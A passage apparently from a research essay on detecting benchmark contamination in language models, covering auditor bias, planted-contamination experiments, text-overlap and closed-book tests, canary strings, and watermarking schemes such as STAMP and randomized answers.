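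An auditor from a third family can separate the two, provided it is neutral. Auditor C's gap is 8 points, auditor A's is 12, and auditor B's is 4, so in this example A and B each favor their own family by 4 points. Awuni and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared different judges' ratings of the same answers.

The tester should calculate the same difference for false alarms. An auditor that is lenient toward its siblings flags fewer of their patches, both memorized and original, so it has more misses and fewer false alarms. If an auditor has more misses on its siblings but not fewer false alarms, it is worse at telling the siblings' memorized patches from their original ones.

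Measuring such differences takes many cases. If there are 60 memorized patches per family and the auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the margin of error on the 8-point difference would be about 17 points either way. Reducing the margin to 8 points would take about 260 patches per family, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about twice as many.

Fiedler's data contain a small real example, because one of the two judges, Gemma 4 31B, belongs to the same family as one of the two models. The other judge, Mistral Large, is unrelated to either model. The measure is one minus the sum of the two error rates, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

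| Subject | Judge | Gemma's answers | Qwen's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 |

The Mistral judge has nearly the same problem with Gemma's biology answers as the Gemma judge does, so the Gemma judge's biology results alone don't show that it can't judge its own family. The crossed difference is −0.058 in biology and +0.089 in mathematics, and both are probably within the margin of error. The judges marked answers as right or wrong, so the example illustrates the method but provides little evidence about memorization.

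### Experiments with planted contamination

Several groups have deliberately trained models on benchmark items, mostly to test statistical detectors. These detectors typically use the probabilities a model assigns to tokens and involve no judge.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of open models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. In each pair, one model trained on ordinary English text and the other on the same text with additions, including benchmark questions and their answers. They randomized how often each added item appeared. The table gives detection results for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using the larger model. Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a planted question above an unseen one.

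| Copies in the training data | Detector using all tokens | Detector focusing on the least likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The same detector is nearly useless at one copy and nearly perfect at 64, so an error rate means little without the number of copies it was measured at. Even one copy, though, was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks in models trained on a smaller corpus.

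*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports the most discouraging results. It trained models on a random half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, then tested how well ten detectors could tell the two halves apart. For a small Qwen model, the best detector averaged 0.89 and a simple one based on token probabilities averaged 0.75.

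After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, those averages fell to 0.80 and 0.61. The model had not forgotten the planted questions, since it still averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data at both stages. The researchers traced most of the concealment to clipping, a standard technique that limits how far unusual answers can move the model in one update. With clipping turned off, the simple detector stayed at 0.73.

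Detection was even worse when the contamination came last. The researchers trained four finished reasoning models only on the planted questions and worked answers. The models' average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but the detector that had scored 0.89 averaged between 0.52 and 0.66, and most other detectors performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident about the unseen half of the questions, so there was little difference to detect. Comparing each model with its earlier version would have shown the change, but outsiders rarely have one.

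A detector that looks for verbatim output scored only 0.50 to 0.57 on the four models. The researchers think reasoning models absorb the method in a worked answer without settling on particular wording. An LLM auditor that compares patches uses different evidence, so these figures don't predict its miss rate. But a coding model that learns the method of a fix without its exact text may produce the reworded patches that comparison seldom catches.

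The form of the planted text also matters. Shihab and colleagues planted 200 reading-comprehension questions in a small model, four copies each, and compared it with an otherwise identical model without them in five separate runs. The numbers measure how far the planted questions stood out from unseen ones, in standard deviations.

| What the model trained on | Effect |
|---|---|
| The exact question and answer | 1.01 |
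| A paraphrase | 0.70 |
| The same words in a different order | 0.44 |
| The answer alone | −0.01 |

Planting only the answers seemed to leave a trace of 0.19, but the twin showed the same shift, so the shift was not evidence of a trace. This matters for SWE-bench because a model often encounters a gold patch in a project's code without the issue it fixes. Planting issues and fixes together may therefore test a kind of contamination that is easier to detect.

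Planting only exact copies can also hide a detector's weaknesses. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* tested a detector that compares a model's accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. The detector caught 62% to 86% of the contaminated models in most conditions but systematically missed models that had trained on the paraphrases.

### The nearest test of an LLM auditor

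No published study appears to have deliberately trained a model on known fixes and measured how often an LLM auditor recognizes the resulting solutions as memorized. The closest precedent, *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023), took ten items from each of 14 dataset sections, gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the beginning of each item, and asked for the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether the completions matched the originals, which made this an audit within one family. A section counted as contaminated if one completion matched exactly or two nearly matched.

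When GPT-4 judged its own completions, its verdicts agreed with those of two human experts on all 14 sections. It caught all seven contaminated sections and raised no false alarms, but by the same calculation as for the 60 planted cases, seven out of seven is compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%. When it judged GPT-3.5's completions, it agreed with the experts on 13 of 14 sections. It missed the only section the experts had found contaminated, so an auditor that never flagged anything would have agreed with them just as often.

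The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had not seemed to know, and GPT-4 then found at least one exact match in each. This tested GPT-4 on planted contamination, but the test was small and easy. GPT-4 had to recognize recited text, while Anthropic's auditor has to decide whether working code came from memory.

### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

Many experiments plant items by fine-tuning a finished model shortly before the test, which probably makes the items easier to detect than natural contamination. Wei and colleagues found that a model given the planted texts only in the first quarter of training did not remember them at the end. A model given them only in the last quarter memorized more than one given them throughout.

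Model size and the amount of training text also complicate the comparison. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones, but training on more text weakened the memory of any one item. Frontier models are much larger and train on far more text, so they could memorize a given item more or less easily than these models did. An auditor that does badly on easy planted cases will probably do badly on natural ones, but doing well on planted cases is weaker evidence that it will do well on natural ones.

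A developer could get closer to natural conditions by writing a few hundred new tasks and mixing a random half of them into the ordinary training data of its next model. The model would then go through its usual later training, including the reinforcement learning that hides contamination from statistical detectors. Adding the tasks would take negligible extra computing. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the planted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not reduce the models' general ability. Training a second frontier model without the planted tasks would be too expensive, so the developer would have to use the other half of the tasks as the comparison.

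### What human labels add

Human experts can supply cases of contamination that arose naturally rather than being planted. Chen, Yang and colleagues had experts question models about SWE-bench Verified tasks without showing the models the code, the tests or the gold patch. The experts revealed each issue piece by piece, from general to specific, and checked the replies for details they had not yet disclosed. Every model showed some evidence of leakage, such as naming an affected file, on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

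That is at least 90 tasks per model, more than the 60 in the example above. An auditor could score the same models' patches for those tasks, and clearing many of them would be a bad sign about the auditor. But a model that can recall a patch may not have used that memory to write its own, and an expert may mistake a good guess for recall, especially after revealing most of the issue. Repeating the procedure on tasks newer than the models would show how often experts make that mistake.

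Programmers can help check the auditor's idea of what "any competent solver" would write. A tester can ask them to fix the bug without seeing the gold patch and count how many arrive at its distinctive features. If ten programmers solve a task and none uses the gold patch's helper functions, the share of all programmers who would use them could still be as high as about 26%. That would rule out an auditor's estimate of 40%, but not one of 20%. Programmers are less useful for judging where finished patches came from, because they can't tell from the patches alone any better than an auditor can.

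## Detecting memorization without a model's verdict

Some tests for memorization replace the auditor's judgment with a count, such as how many lines two patches share or how many files a model can name without seeing the code. Anyone who repeats the count gets the same result, and a model's preference for its own family can't affect it. But a model that has memorized nothing will also match some lines and guess some file names correctly. To interpret the count, a tester has to know roughly what such a model would score, and most of these tests lack a good estimate of that.

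### Text overlap

The simplest count compares the model's patch with the gold patch. Jaccard similarity is the number of lines that appear in both patches, divided by the number of distinct lines in the two patches together. If the gold patch adds 10 lines, the model adds 8 and 6 of them match, the similarity is:

```
6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 6 / 12 = 0.5
```

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 70 refactoring tasks, in which a model reorganizes code without changing what the code does. The comparison ignored spacing and included only solutions that passed. The average similarity was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On 90 tasks that involved writing new tests, the averages for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were between 0.08 and 0.11.

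The team concluded that passing refactoring solutions share a third to a half of their added lines with the gold patch. That understates the overlap, because the measure divides the shared lines by all the lines that appear in either patch. In the example above, the similarity is 0.5, yet three quarters of the model's lines match. For two patches of equal length, a similarity of 0.51 means about 68% of each patch's lines match, and 0.35 means about 52%.

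These figures are still weak evidence of memorization. Refactoring often moves existing code to a new place, so any correct solution will add many of the same lines. Tests leave the programmer more freedom, which probably explains the much lower averages. To tell how much overlap is suspicious, the team would need to know how much independent solutions to the same tasks overlap.

An average can also hide copying. A figure of 0.51 could mean that every solution overlaps moderately with the gold patch, or that half copy it and the rest share almost nothing with it. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that memorization would produce a cluster of scores near 1 and that their results don't fit this pattern, but they published only the averages. They acknowledge that the screen can't rule out contamination.

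Jaccard similarity can rank a recalled patch below an original one. In the invented example about web addresses, the gold patch adds three lines. The original candidate adds two, one of which matches, so its similarity is 1/4, or 0.25. The recalled candidate without its comment adds three lines, because it splits one of the gold patch's lines in two. Only one of the three matches, so its similarity is 1/5, or 0.20. Including the copied comment would raise the similarity to 0.40, which shows why Anthropic's rule-based check looks at comments.

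### Withholding information

Another approach is to withhold information that a model would need to work out the answer and count how often it succeeds anyway. Liang and colleagues ran this test on several groups of tasks, asking ten models to name the file that needed fixing given only the issue text and the project's name.

They also deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in each model's code that also appeared in the correct version. The last column below gives the highest share any model reached.

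| Tasks | Models naming the correct file | Highest overlap in rewritten functions |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | Up to 53% | 13.9% |

Some issues, including 27% of those in Verified, mention a file path or import statement that gives the answer away. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded these issues.

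The newer issues are the most useful comparison because they come from the same projects. A programmer who has worked on Django for years could legitimately name the right file for many issues from knowledge of the project. If such knowledge fully explained the models' accuracy, they should do about as well on the newer issues, but their accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower at either end of the range. This suggests some memory of the particular issues, although projects also add and move files over time.

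Liang and colleagues also attribute the gap between Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks to memorization. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear issues, and clear issues make it easier to guess which file needs fixing. In the function test, a model that has memorized an older copy of the project can score well without having trained on the fix, because a gold patch often changes only a few lines of a function.

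In a third test, the models saw the code just before each change and had to continue it. o3-mini reproduced at least one change word for word on 11.7% of Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest rate, at 31.6%. The researchers did not report the same test on tasks outside the benchmark. Nearly a third of Verified tasks change only one or two lines, which a strong model might sometimes guess.

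In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, experts questioned models about Verified tasks and graded how much the models recalled, from nothing to the text of the patch or tests. These grades are still opinions, though they come from people instead of a model.

In their main experiment, Chen, Yang and colleagues counted how many tasks models solved before and after the tasks were altered. They renamed each project's files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issue, and reordered and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. In the three models on which the team tested each change separately, renaming had the largest effect.

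New names might make the code harder to understand, since "Ledger" describes a database query less well than "Query" does. To check this, the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with either set of names. On Verified, its score had fallen from 46.8% to 35.6% with the new names. The comparison only weakly supports the team's interpretation, because the same proportional drop would have been only four or five of the newer tasks.

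The drop also measures familiarity with a project more than recall of its fixes. The researchers analyzed the work logs of two models and found that more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the code. A model that has learned the layout of Django's code has an advantage on SWE-bench even if its training data didn't include the gold patches. It would lose that advantage on a company's private code, so the lower score may be the better guide for many customers.

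### Repeated sessions

A model that has memorized a fix might write the same patch every time, while a model that works out the fix might write a different patch on each attempt. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) builds a test on this premise. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote patches for nine Verified tasks, in five separate sessions per task, seeing only the issue text. Song set the model to choose the most likely token at every step, but small differences in how the hardware runs can still change the output.

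```
contamination score = 0.5 × similarity to the gold patch
                    + 0.3 × (1 − diversity)
                    + 0.2 × (1 − spread)
```

Diversity measures how much the five patches differ from one another. Spread is the standard deviation of their similarity to the gold patch. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

Two Django tasks scored 1.000 and 0.956, and all five patches for each task were identical to one another and close to the gold patch. An Astropy task scored 0.641. The other six tasks scored between 0.368 and 0.529, and their patches varied. Song describes this as perfect separation between contaminated and genuine solutions.

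The separation is perfect only because Song relabeled two tasks after seeing the results. Song had chosen three tasks because of earlier reports of memorization, three because of faulty tests, and three as controls. Song then reclassified one of the suspected tasks as genuine because its patches varied, and one of the tasks with faulty tests as contaminated because its patches were nearly identical.

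Repeated answers are doubtful evidence of memorization, because a model may also repeat an answer when the task is easy. The two Django tasks were the only two of the nine tasks that Opus 4.6 solved. Its answers to them averaged 154 and 256 tokens, while its answers to the six tasks where they varied averaged more than 1,000. A short, obvious fix leaves little room for variation. The controls could not reveal this problem because Song picked tasks that models usually fail, and Opus 4.6 solved none of them. Easy tasks newer than the model would have been a better control.

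The issue text may also have suggested the fix. Song cites an earlier finding that the issue or its comments contained the solution for about a third of successful SWE-bench patches, but does not report checking the two Django issues for this.

The formula gives a lot of weight to repetition. A model that writes the same patch every time gets 0.5 for repetition alone, so a similarity of only 0.2 to the gold patch brings it to the threshold. The Astropy task exceeded the threshold this way, with a similarity of 0.283. Song suggests that the model had memorized some other solution, perhaps from an online discussion, but it may simply have come up with the same approach in all five attempts.

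Memorized answers don't always recur when a model is sampled repeatedly. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) trained small Pythia models on benchmark questions and answers, then sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how closely they matched the model's most likely answer. When the training data contained one copy of each item, this repetition test separated planted items from unseen ones with 50% to 53% accuracy in all nine set-ups, where guessing would give 50%. A test based on token probabilities reached 100% in one of the same set-ups. With ten copies, the repetition test reached 96% in one set-up but stayed at about 50% in several others.

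The largest model in that experiment had 410 million parameters, and larger models memorize more readily, so repetition may work better on a model like Opus 4.6. But Sela shows that a model can learn from a benchmark item and still give varied answers, so variation is weak evidence that a model solved a task independently.

### Closed-book tests

A closed-book test removes the sources a model is supposed to consult. Anthropic ran one by testing Mythos Preview on BrowseComp without search, and its preferred upper bound on memorization was 15.1% of the questions. With search, the model scored 86.9%.

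For a rough estimate of how much memorization could matter, suppose the model had memorized the answers to 15.1% of the questions and got all of them right in the main test. Without those questions, its score would be (86.9 − 15.1) / (100 − 15.1), or 84.6%. That is still high, but the 2.3-point drop equals most of the model's 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have memorized answers too, so a fair comparison would need the same closed-book test on both models.

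*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests models without tools on old and new questions. Six models from other developers answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four tries. On new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2%.

The gap shows that the models already knew a lot about the subjects of the older questions. It doesn't show that they had seen the questions or answers, since a model with broad knowledge could work out some of the answers, as *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges. Unpublished questions about old facts would test memorization better, because a model could use general knowledge but not a leaked answer.

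A model may also fail in the real test on a question it can answer closed-book. In another experiment, the models could search a fixed collection of documents, but the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answers. MiniMax M2.5 had answered 44.5% of the questions correctly without tools, but with this search it answered 8.0% correctly. Unhelpful search results apparently led it away from answers it could have given from memory. Subtracting every closed-book success from a model's score would therefore exaggerate the effect of memory.

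Benchmark makers can use the same test to screen individual questions before publication. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark about reasoning over long documents, had two OpenAI models and one Google model try each of 1,604 questions without the documents, and flagged a question if at least two models answered it correctly. Requiring two correct answers protects against lucky guesses but misses questions that only one model has memorized.

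The equivalent for a coding task is to hide the repository, as Song did. Opus 4.6 wrote patches for the two Django tasks without access to the real code, yet the patches fitted that code and passed the tests. This is better evidence of memory than the repetition was, provided the issues did not quote the relevant code.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, which outsiders can do only with open models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can convert its state after each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied this method to mathematics problems with numerical answers. They found that models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers when a problem was contaminated, and trained a small classifier to detect this pattern.

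The classifier detected contamination in reworded problems better than tests that look for copied text. For Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 63.1% of the contaminated rephrased problems and 2.2% of the clean ones. A test that asked the model to complete the problem's text flagged 16.7% of the contaminated ones.

However, the contaminated problems came from older collections and the clean ones from newer collections, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize easy problems, since a model could also settle early on its answer to an easy problem. The classifier labeled 94.9% of mathematics questions from MMLU as familiar. The model was much more accurate on those than on the rest, as it would be whether it had memorized them or they were just easier.

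He and colleagues obtained firmer evidence by deliberately training a model on problems that the classifier had almost always labeled clean. As the training became more intensive, the share the classifier flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%, so training on a problem does produce the signal. But by then the model could complete 78.5% of the problem texts exactly, which means the classifier must have missed more than two fifths of the problems the model could recite.

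The method would need substantial changes to work on code, because a patch has no single digit for the model to settle on. It has also been tried only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and other detectors have done badly on reasoning models.

### Contamination without copied text

A model can also benefit from training on a problem that is equivalent to a benchmark item but worded differently. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) calls this soft contamination. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found equivalents for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming site CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

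Ordinary filters caught few of these equivalents. The most effective single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents. The team's reconstruction of the filters Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78% for CodeForces and 0.04% for MBPP.

The researchers measured the effect on scores by training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the other half, although the model had not been trained on equivalents of those problems. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR problems made little difference.

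They then tried a more realistic dose, mixing four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR problems into 10,000 ordinary training examples. They had estimated this rate from the equivalents of MBPP problems in Olmo 3's data. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than otherwise similar models on the half of the benchmark without equivalents. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap came from the comparison model getting worse during training. The dose may also be too high for MuSR, since the team found no equivalents of MuSR problems in the data they searched.

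The effect varies between benchmarks. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles did not help on that benchmark and sometimes lowered scores. Training on equivalents of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a real improvement in programming.

A developer that trains a model on many thousands of GitHub issues and fixes could plausibly raise its SWE-bench score in a similar way, though Spiesberger and colleagues did not test SWE-bench. The model's patches need not resemble the gold patches, so an auditor would be right to find no memorization. Removing flagged problems wouldn't correct the score, because the model would also have improved on problems whose equivalents it had never seen. Whether such a gain is misleading depends on how far it extends beyond the benchmark. Olmo 3's gains on MuSR did not carry over to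 a related set of detective puzzles, but it scored close to chance on those puzzles throughout, so they were a poor test.

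## Canary strings and other marks planted in benchmarks

Overlap counts and closed-book scores have no known baseline for a model that hasn't memorized the answers. Benchmark makers can create one by planting a random mark in the benchmark before they publish it. A model that never saw the benchmark can match the mark only by luck, and the odds of that are easy to calculate.

### The BIG-bench string

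BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, has one unique string of hexadecimal digits in its task files. Its makers wanted people who discussed the benchmark to include the string too. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks built their own strings around this one, so a developer who filters out text containing the original also removes text containing theirs.

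The string's first use is to filter training data. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped documents that contained the BIG-bench string or a similar string from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that worked on AI safety tests.

The second use is a check by outsiders, who ask the finished model to complete the string. A 32-digit hexadecimal string has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that gets it right must have seen it. The tester has to turn off web search first, or the model may look it up.

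### Models that know the string

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that OpenAI said it had inadvertently mixed parts of BIG-bench into GPT-4's training data, and that it didn't evaluate the model on the benchmark. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relayed a finding that GPT-4-base (the version without chat training) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could both reproduce BIG-bench's canary string. GPT-4-base also recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks.

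*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to the list of models that can recite a canary string. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, took the fact that Gemini reliably recites the string as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, replied that the company filters out text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the canary string is present. He considers this stronger than searching for the string, because it should also catch a forum thread that quotes a question without the string. This filtering can't catch a benchmark that Google didn't think to look for, but a search for the shared string might. Orr wrote that he would do both if it were up to him.

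The Opus 4.5 case is harder to explain, because Anthropic says it did filter on the string. Anthropic had found that formatting changes could get documents past its filters, so the filter might have missed a copy of the string with a line break in the middle. It may also not have covered every source of training data. Anthropic doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

When a model recites a canary string, some text containing that string was in its training data. The text could be a benchmark file or a blog post about canary strings. Many benchmarks share the BIG-bench string, so reciting it also doesn't identify which of them leaked. The task code that GPT-4-base recalled is much better evidence of a leak because it came from the benchmark itself, but it doesn't show that the model used its memory to answer a question.

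### The ranking test

If a tester can see the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, the model doesn't have to recite anything. Suppose the benchmark's makers drew their string at random from a large set of strings in the same format. The tester draws 999 others that nobody has published and ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model gives them. A model that has never seen the true string has no reason to prefer it, so every rank is equally likely:

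```
p = rank of the true string / number of strings compared
```

First place out of 1,000 gives p = 0.001, and 30th place gives p = 0.03.

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this kind of ranking. The researchers inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into the training text of a small language model, and the trained model gave that number a higher probability than any alternative. They used a measure called exposure, which is log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank). With a billion possible numbers, a rank of 1 gives an exposure of 29.9 and a rank of 1,000 gives 19.9.

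*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains why most other tests lack a reliable false-alarm rate. Like WikiMIA, they compare the suspected text with texts that differ from it in other ways, such as age. A random string avoids this problem as long as publishing it doesn't affect what other people write. In the paper's hypothetical example, J. K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random over "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of references to the character.

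The BIG-bench string has a milder form of the same problem, since people quote it in articles about canaries. A benchmark could carry separate strings for filtering and testing, because developers have to know which string to search for when they filter, but a test string should be obscure.

The test can also miss a string that appears only a few times. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) studied random-looking codes that occur naturally in the training data of BLOOM-176B, a large open model. One long code gave a very strong signal after 12 occurrences, but detection was robust only above about 90. A benchmark with hundreds of marked files could reach that number, but one stored in a single file probably wouldn't unless other sites copied it with the string intact.

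### Why a negative result is weak

A model that can't reproduce the string may still have trained on the questions, because copies of a benchmark often omit the string. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how this can happen by accident. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has no training portion, but the site that hosts it gives the whole test the default label "train". The developers' software selected data by label, so it included the test and produced paraphrases of it. The model's GPQA scores then rose so gradually that the developers couldn't distinguish the effect of the paraphrases from real improvement. A canary string in the original file would probably not have survived the paraphrasing.

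Benchmark questions can also leak through published work logs. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a benchmark with restricted access, and its researchers took care never to store the questions. When they checked their files before release, they found 5,669 matches with the benchmark's text in 198 files, because the models had restated the questions while reasoning. They withheld the raw logs, but a team that skips this check will publish the questions without any canary. Anthropic suggests that people who publish models' answers to benchmark questions add canary strings to those answers too.

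Many benchmarks never had a string to lose. *Excess Separability* points out that HellaSwag, MATH, MMLU and the ARC science questions all lack one.

SWE-bench's gold patches come from projects such as Django, which published them without canary strings before the benchmark existed. A canary in the benchmark's own files protects only those files. Following OpenAI's advice to honor canaries and put test data behind a password would have the same limit. A model could therefore have trained on every gold patch in SWE-bench and still be unable to reproduce a canary.

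### Watermarked questions

A mark in the wording of the questions is more durable. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, had a language model reword each question while a program influenced its choice of tokens. Before the model writes each token, the program uses a secret key and the two preceding tokens to pick a random half of the vocabulary as "green", then raises the probability of those tokens. In one reworded physics question, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", 73% of the tokens are green, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

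To test a model, the benchmark's owner runs the reworded questions through it and records the token to which it assigns the highest probability at each position. A model that didn't train on the questions should pick green tokens about half the time, while one that did picks them slightly more often because it has learned some of the bias. The test can detect a tiny difference because it combines so many predictions. In one case, 53% green over 47,000 predictions gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

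The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied how often the benchmarks appeared. Gains are in percentage points.

| Copies in training | ARC-Easy: p | Gain | ARC-Challenge: p | Gain | MMLU subset: p | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 4.3 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 0.000002 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 0.000003 | 9.5 | 0.00003 | 9.9 | < 10⁻¹² | 10.2 |
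| 16 | < 10⁻¹² | 18.2 | < 10⁻¹² | 24.9 | < 10⁻¹² | 23.5 |

The test misses the contamination of ARC-Challenge at four copies, probably because that benchmark has the least text. Otherwise, the signal grows with the score gain from contamination. Smaller models needed more copies to gain about 6 points on MMLU, but at that gain their p-values were about the same as those of larger models. This makes the watermark more useful than a canary, which can't be used to tell how contamination affected the score.

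Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in a later paper, *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*. They marked fictional documents and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on them. In training runs of about 10 billion tokens, they couldn't detect documents that appeared once in the training data. The signal was clear only after 8 or 16 passes over the documents, and only when they trained the model from scratch instead of starting from an existing one.

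They also found that one of their two keys gave high readings on existing models that had never trained on the marked text. To get a valid p-value, they rank the true key against a million unused ones, as in the canary test. This keeps the false-alarm rate to its stated level on average over all keys. But a benchmark has only one key, and an unlucky one could produce false alarms on many models, so the benchmark's makers should test a key on clean models before using it.

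Rewording also has limits. Some questions stop making sense when reworded, and mathematics and code leave little room for different wording. A developer that wants to cheat can reword the questions again, or train the model only to produce the answers.

### STAMP

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, make several watermarked rewordings of every question, each with a different key. The benchmark's makers publish one, chosen at random, and keep the others private. They then measure the suspect model's perplexity, or how surprising it finds a text, on each version:

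```
difference = perplexity of public version − average perplexity of private versions
```

A model that has not trained on the public versions should assign them the same probability, on average, as the private versions. If a model assigns the public versions higher probability across hundreds of questions, it has probably trained on them. A standard test for paired measurements turns the differences into a p-value.

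All of STAMP's versions come from the same process, so the tendency of language models to assign higher probability to text by other language models cancels out. That tendency would make it misleading to compare the published rewording with the human original, although doing so would be simpler.

The researchers further trained an existing 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text.

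| Benchmark | p with STAMP | p with rewordings but no watermark | p on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00028 | 0.0051 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 0.00070 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 | 0.38 |

About 600 questions were enough to reach p-values near 0.001, and using more than five private versions helped little. The test also did not flag the contaminated model on questions that carried the same watermark but were not in its training data, so the result depends on the questions and not just on the key.

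The rewordings changed the scores of five models by at most 3.1 points and did not change their ranking. An older kind of mark, which swaps letters for lookalike characters, lowered one model's TriviaQA score by 29 points.

STAMP detects a single exposure, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark test failed to do, probably because STAMP measures familiarity with particular sentences while the watermark test looks for a general bias toward green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that tests based on the probability of the text could detect documents seen once, although they had only two marked and two clean trials for each training schedule. Frontier models train on far more than 10 billion tokens, so neither result shows that a single copy would be detectable in a frontier model.

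### Answers with built-in randomness

The published answers can also carry the mark. *DyePack* (2025) plants items in the test set whose answers a clean model can match only by chance. If there are eight kinds of planted item, and the makers randomly assign each kind one of four answers, a clean model has a 4⁻⁸ chance of matching all eight, or about 1 in 65,000. On multiple-choice tests, the method clearly separated contaminated from clean versions of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

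Another design randomizes every answer. A question might ask for 3 × 4 and tell the solver to add either 1 or 2, so that 13 and 14 are both right. The makers choose one of the two at random for each question and publish only that one. Even a perfect solver should match only half of the published answers. On 500 questions it would match 285 (57%) or more about once in a thousand tries, so a score above that is strong evidence of training on the answers.

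This mark survives paraphrase and translation because a copied answer must keep its value to be useful. But a weaker model can memorize some answers and still score below the ceiling. A model that solves 80% of the questions without memorization would score about 40%, and it would have to memorize about 28% of the published answers to reach 57%. Scores also become noisier, even without memorization, because chance determines whether a correct solution matches the published answer.

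The SWE-bench task that requires the function name `get_annotation` works this way by accident, but nobody knows the odds of guessing that name.

### Who has to cooperate

| Method | Exposure or memorization needed for detection | What the benchmark's makers must do | What the tester needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a canary | No measured threshold | Plant the string before release | Ordinary access |
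| Ranking a canary | About 90 occurrences in BLOOM-176B | Draw the string at random | Token probabilities |
| Watermarked questions | 4 copies on two of three benchmarks (Sander and colleagues); 8 (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | Reword every question and guard the key | The model's top prediction at every position |
| STAMP | 1 copy in a small model | Keep several rewordings private | Token probabilities |
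| Randomized answers | 28% of answers memorized, in the example above | Write questions with several right answers | Ordinary access |

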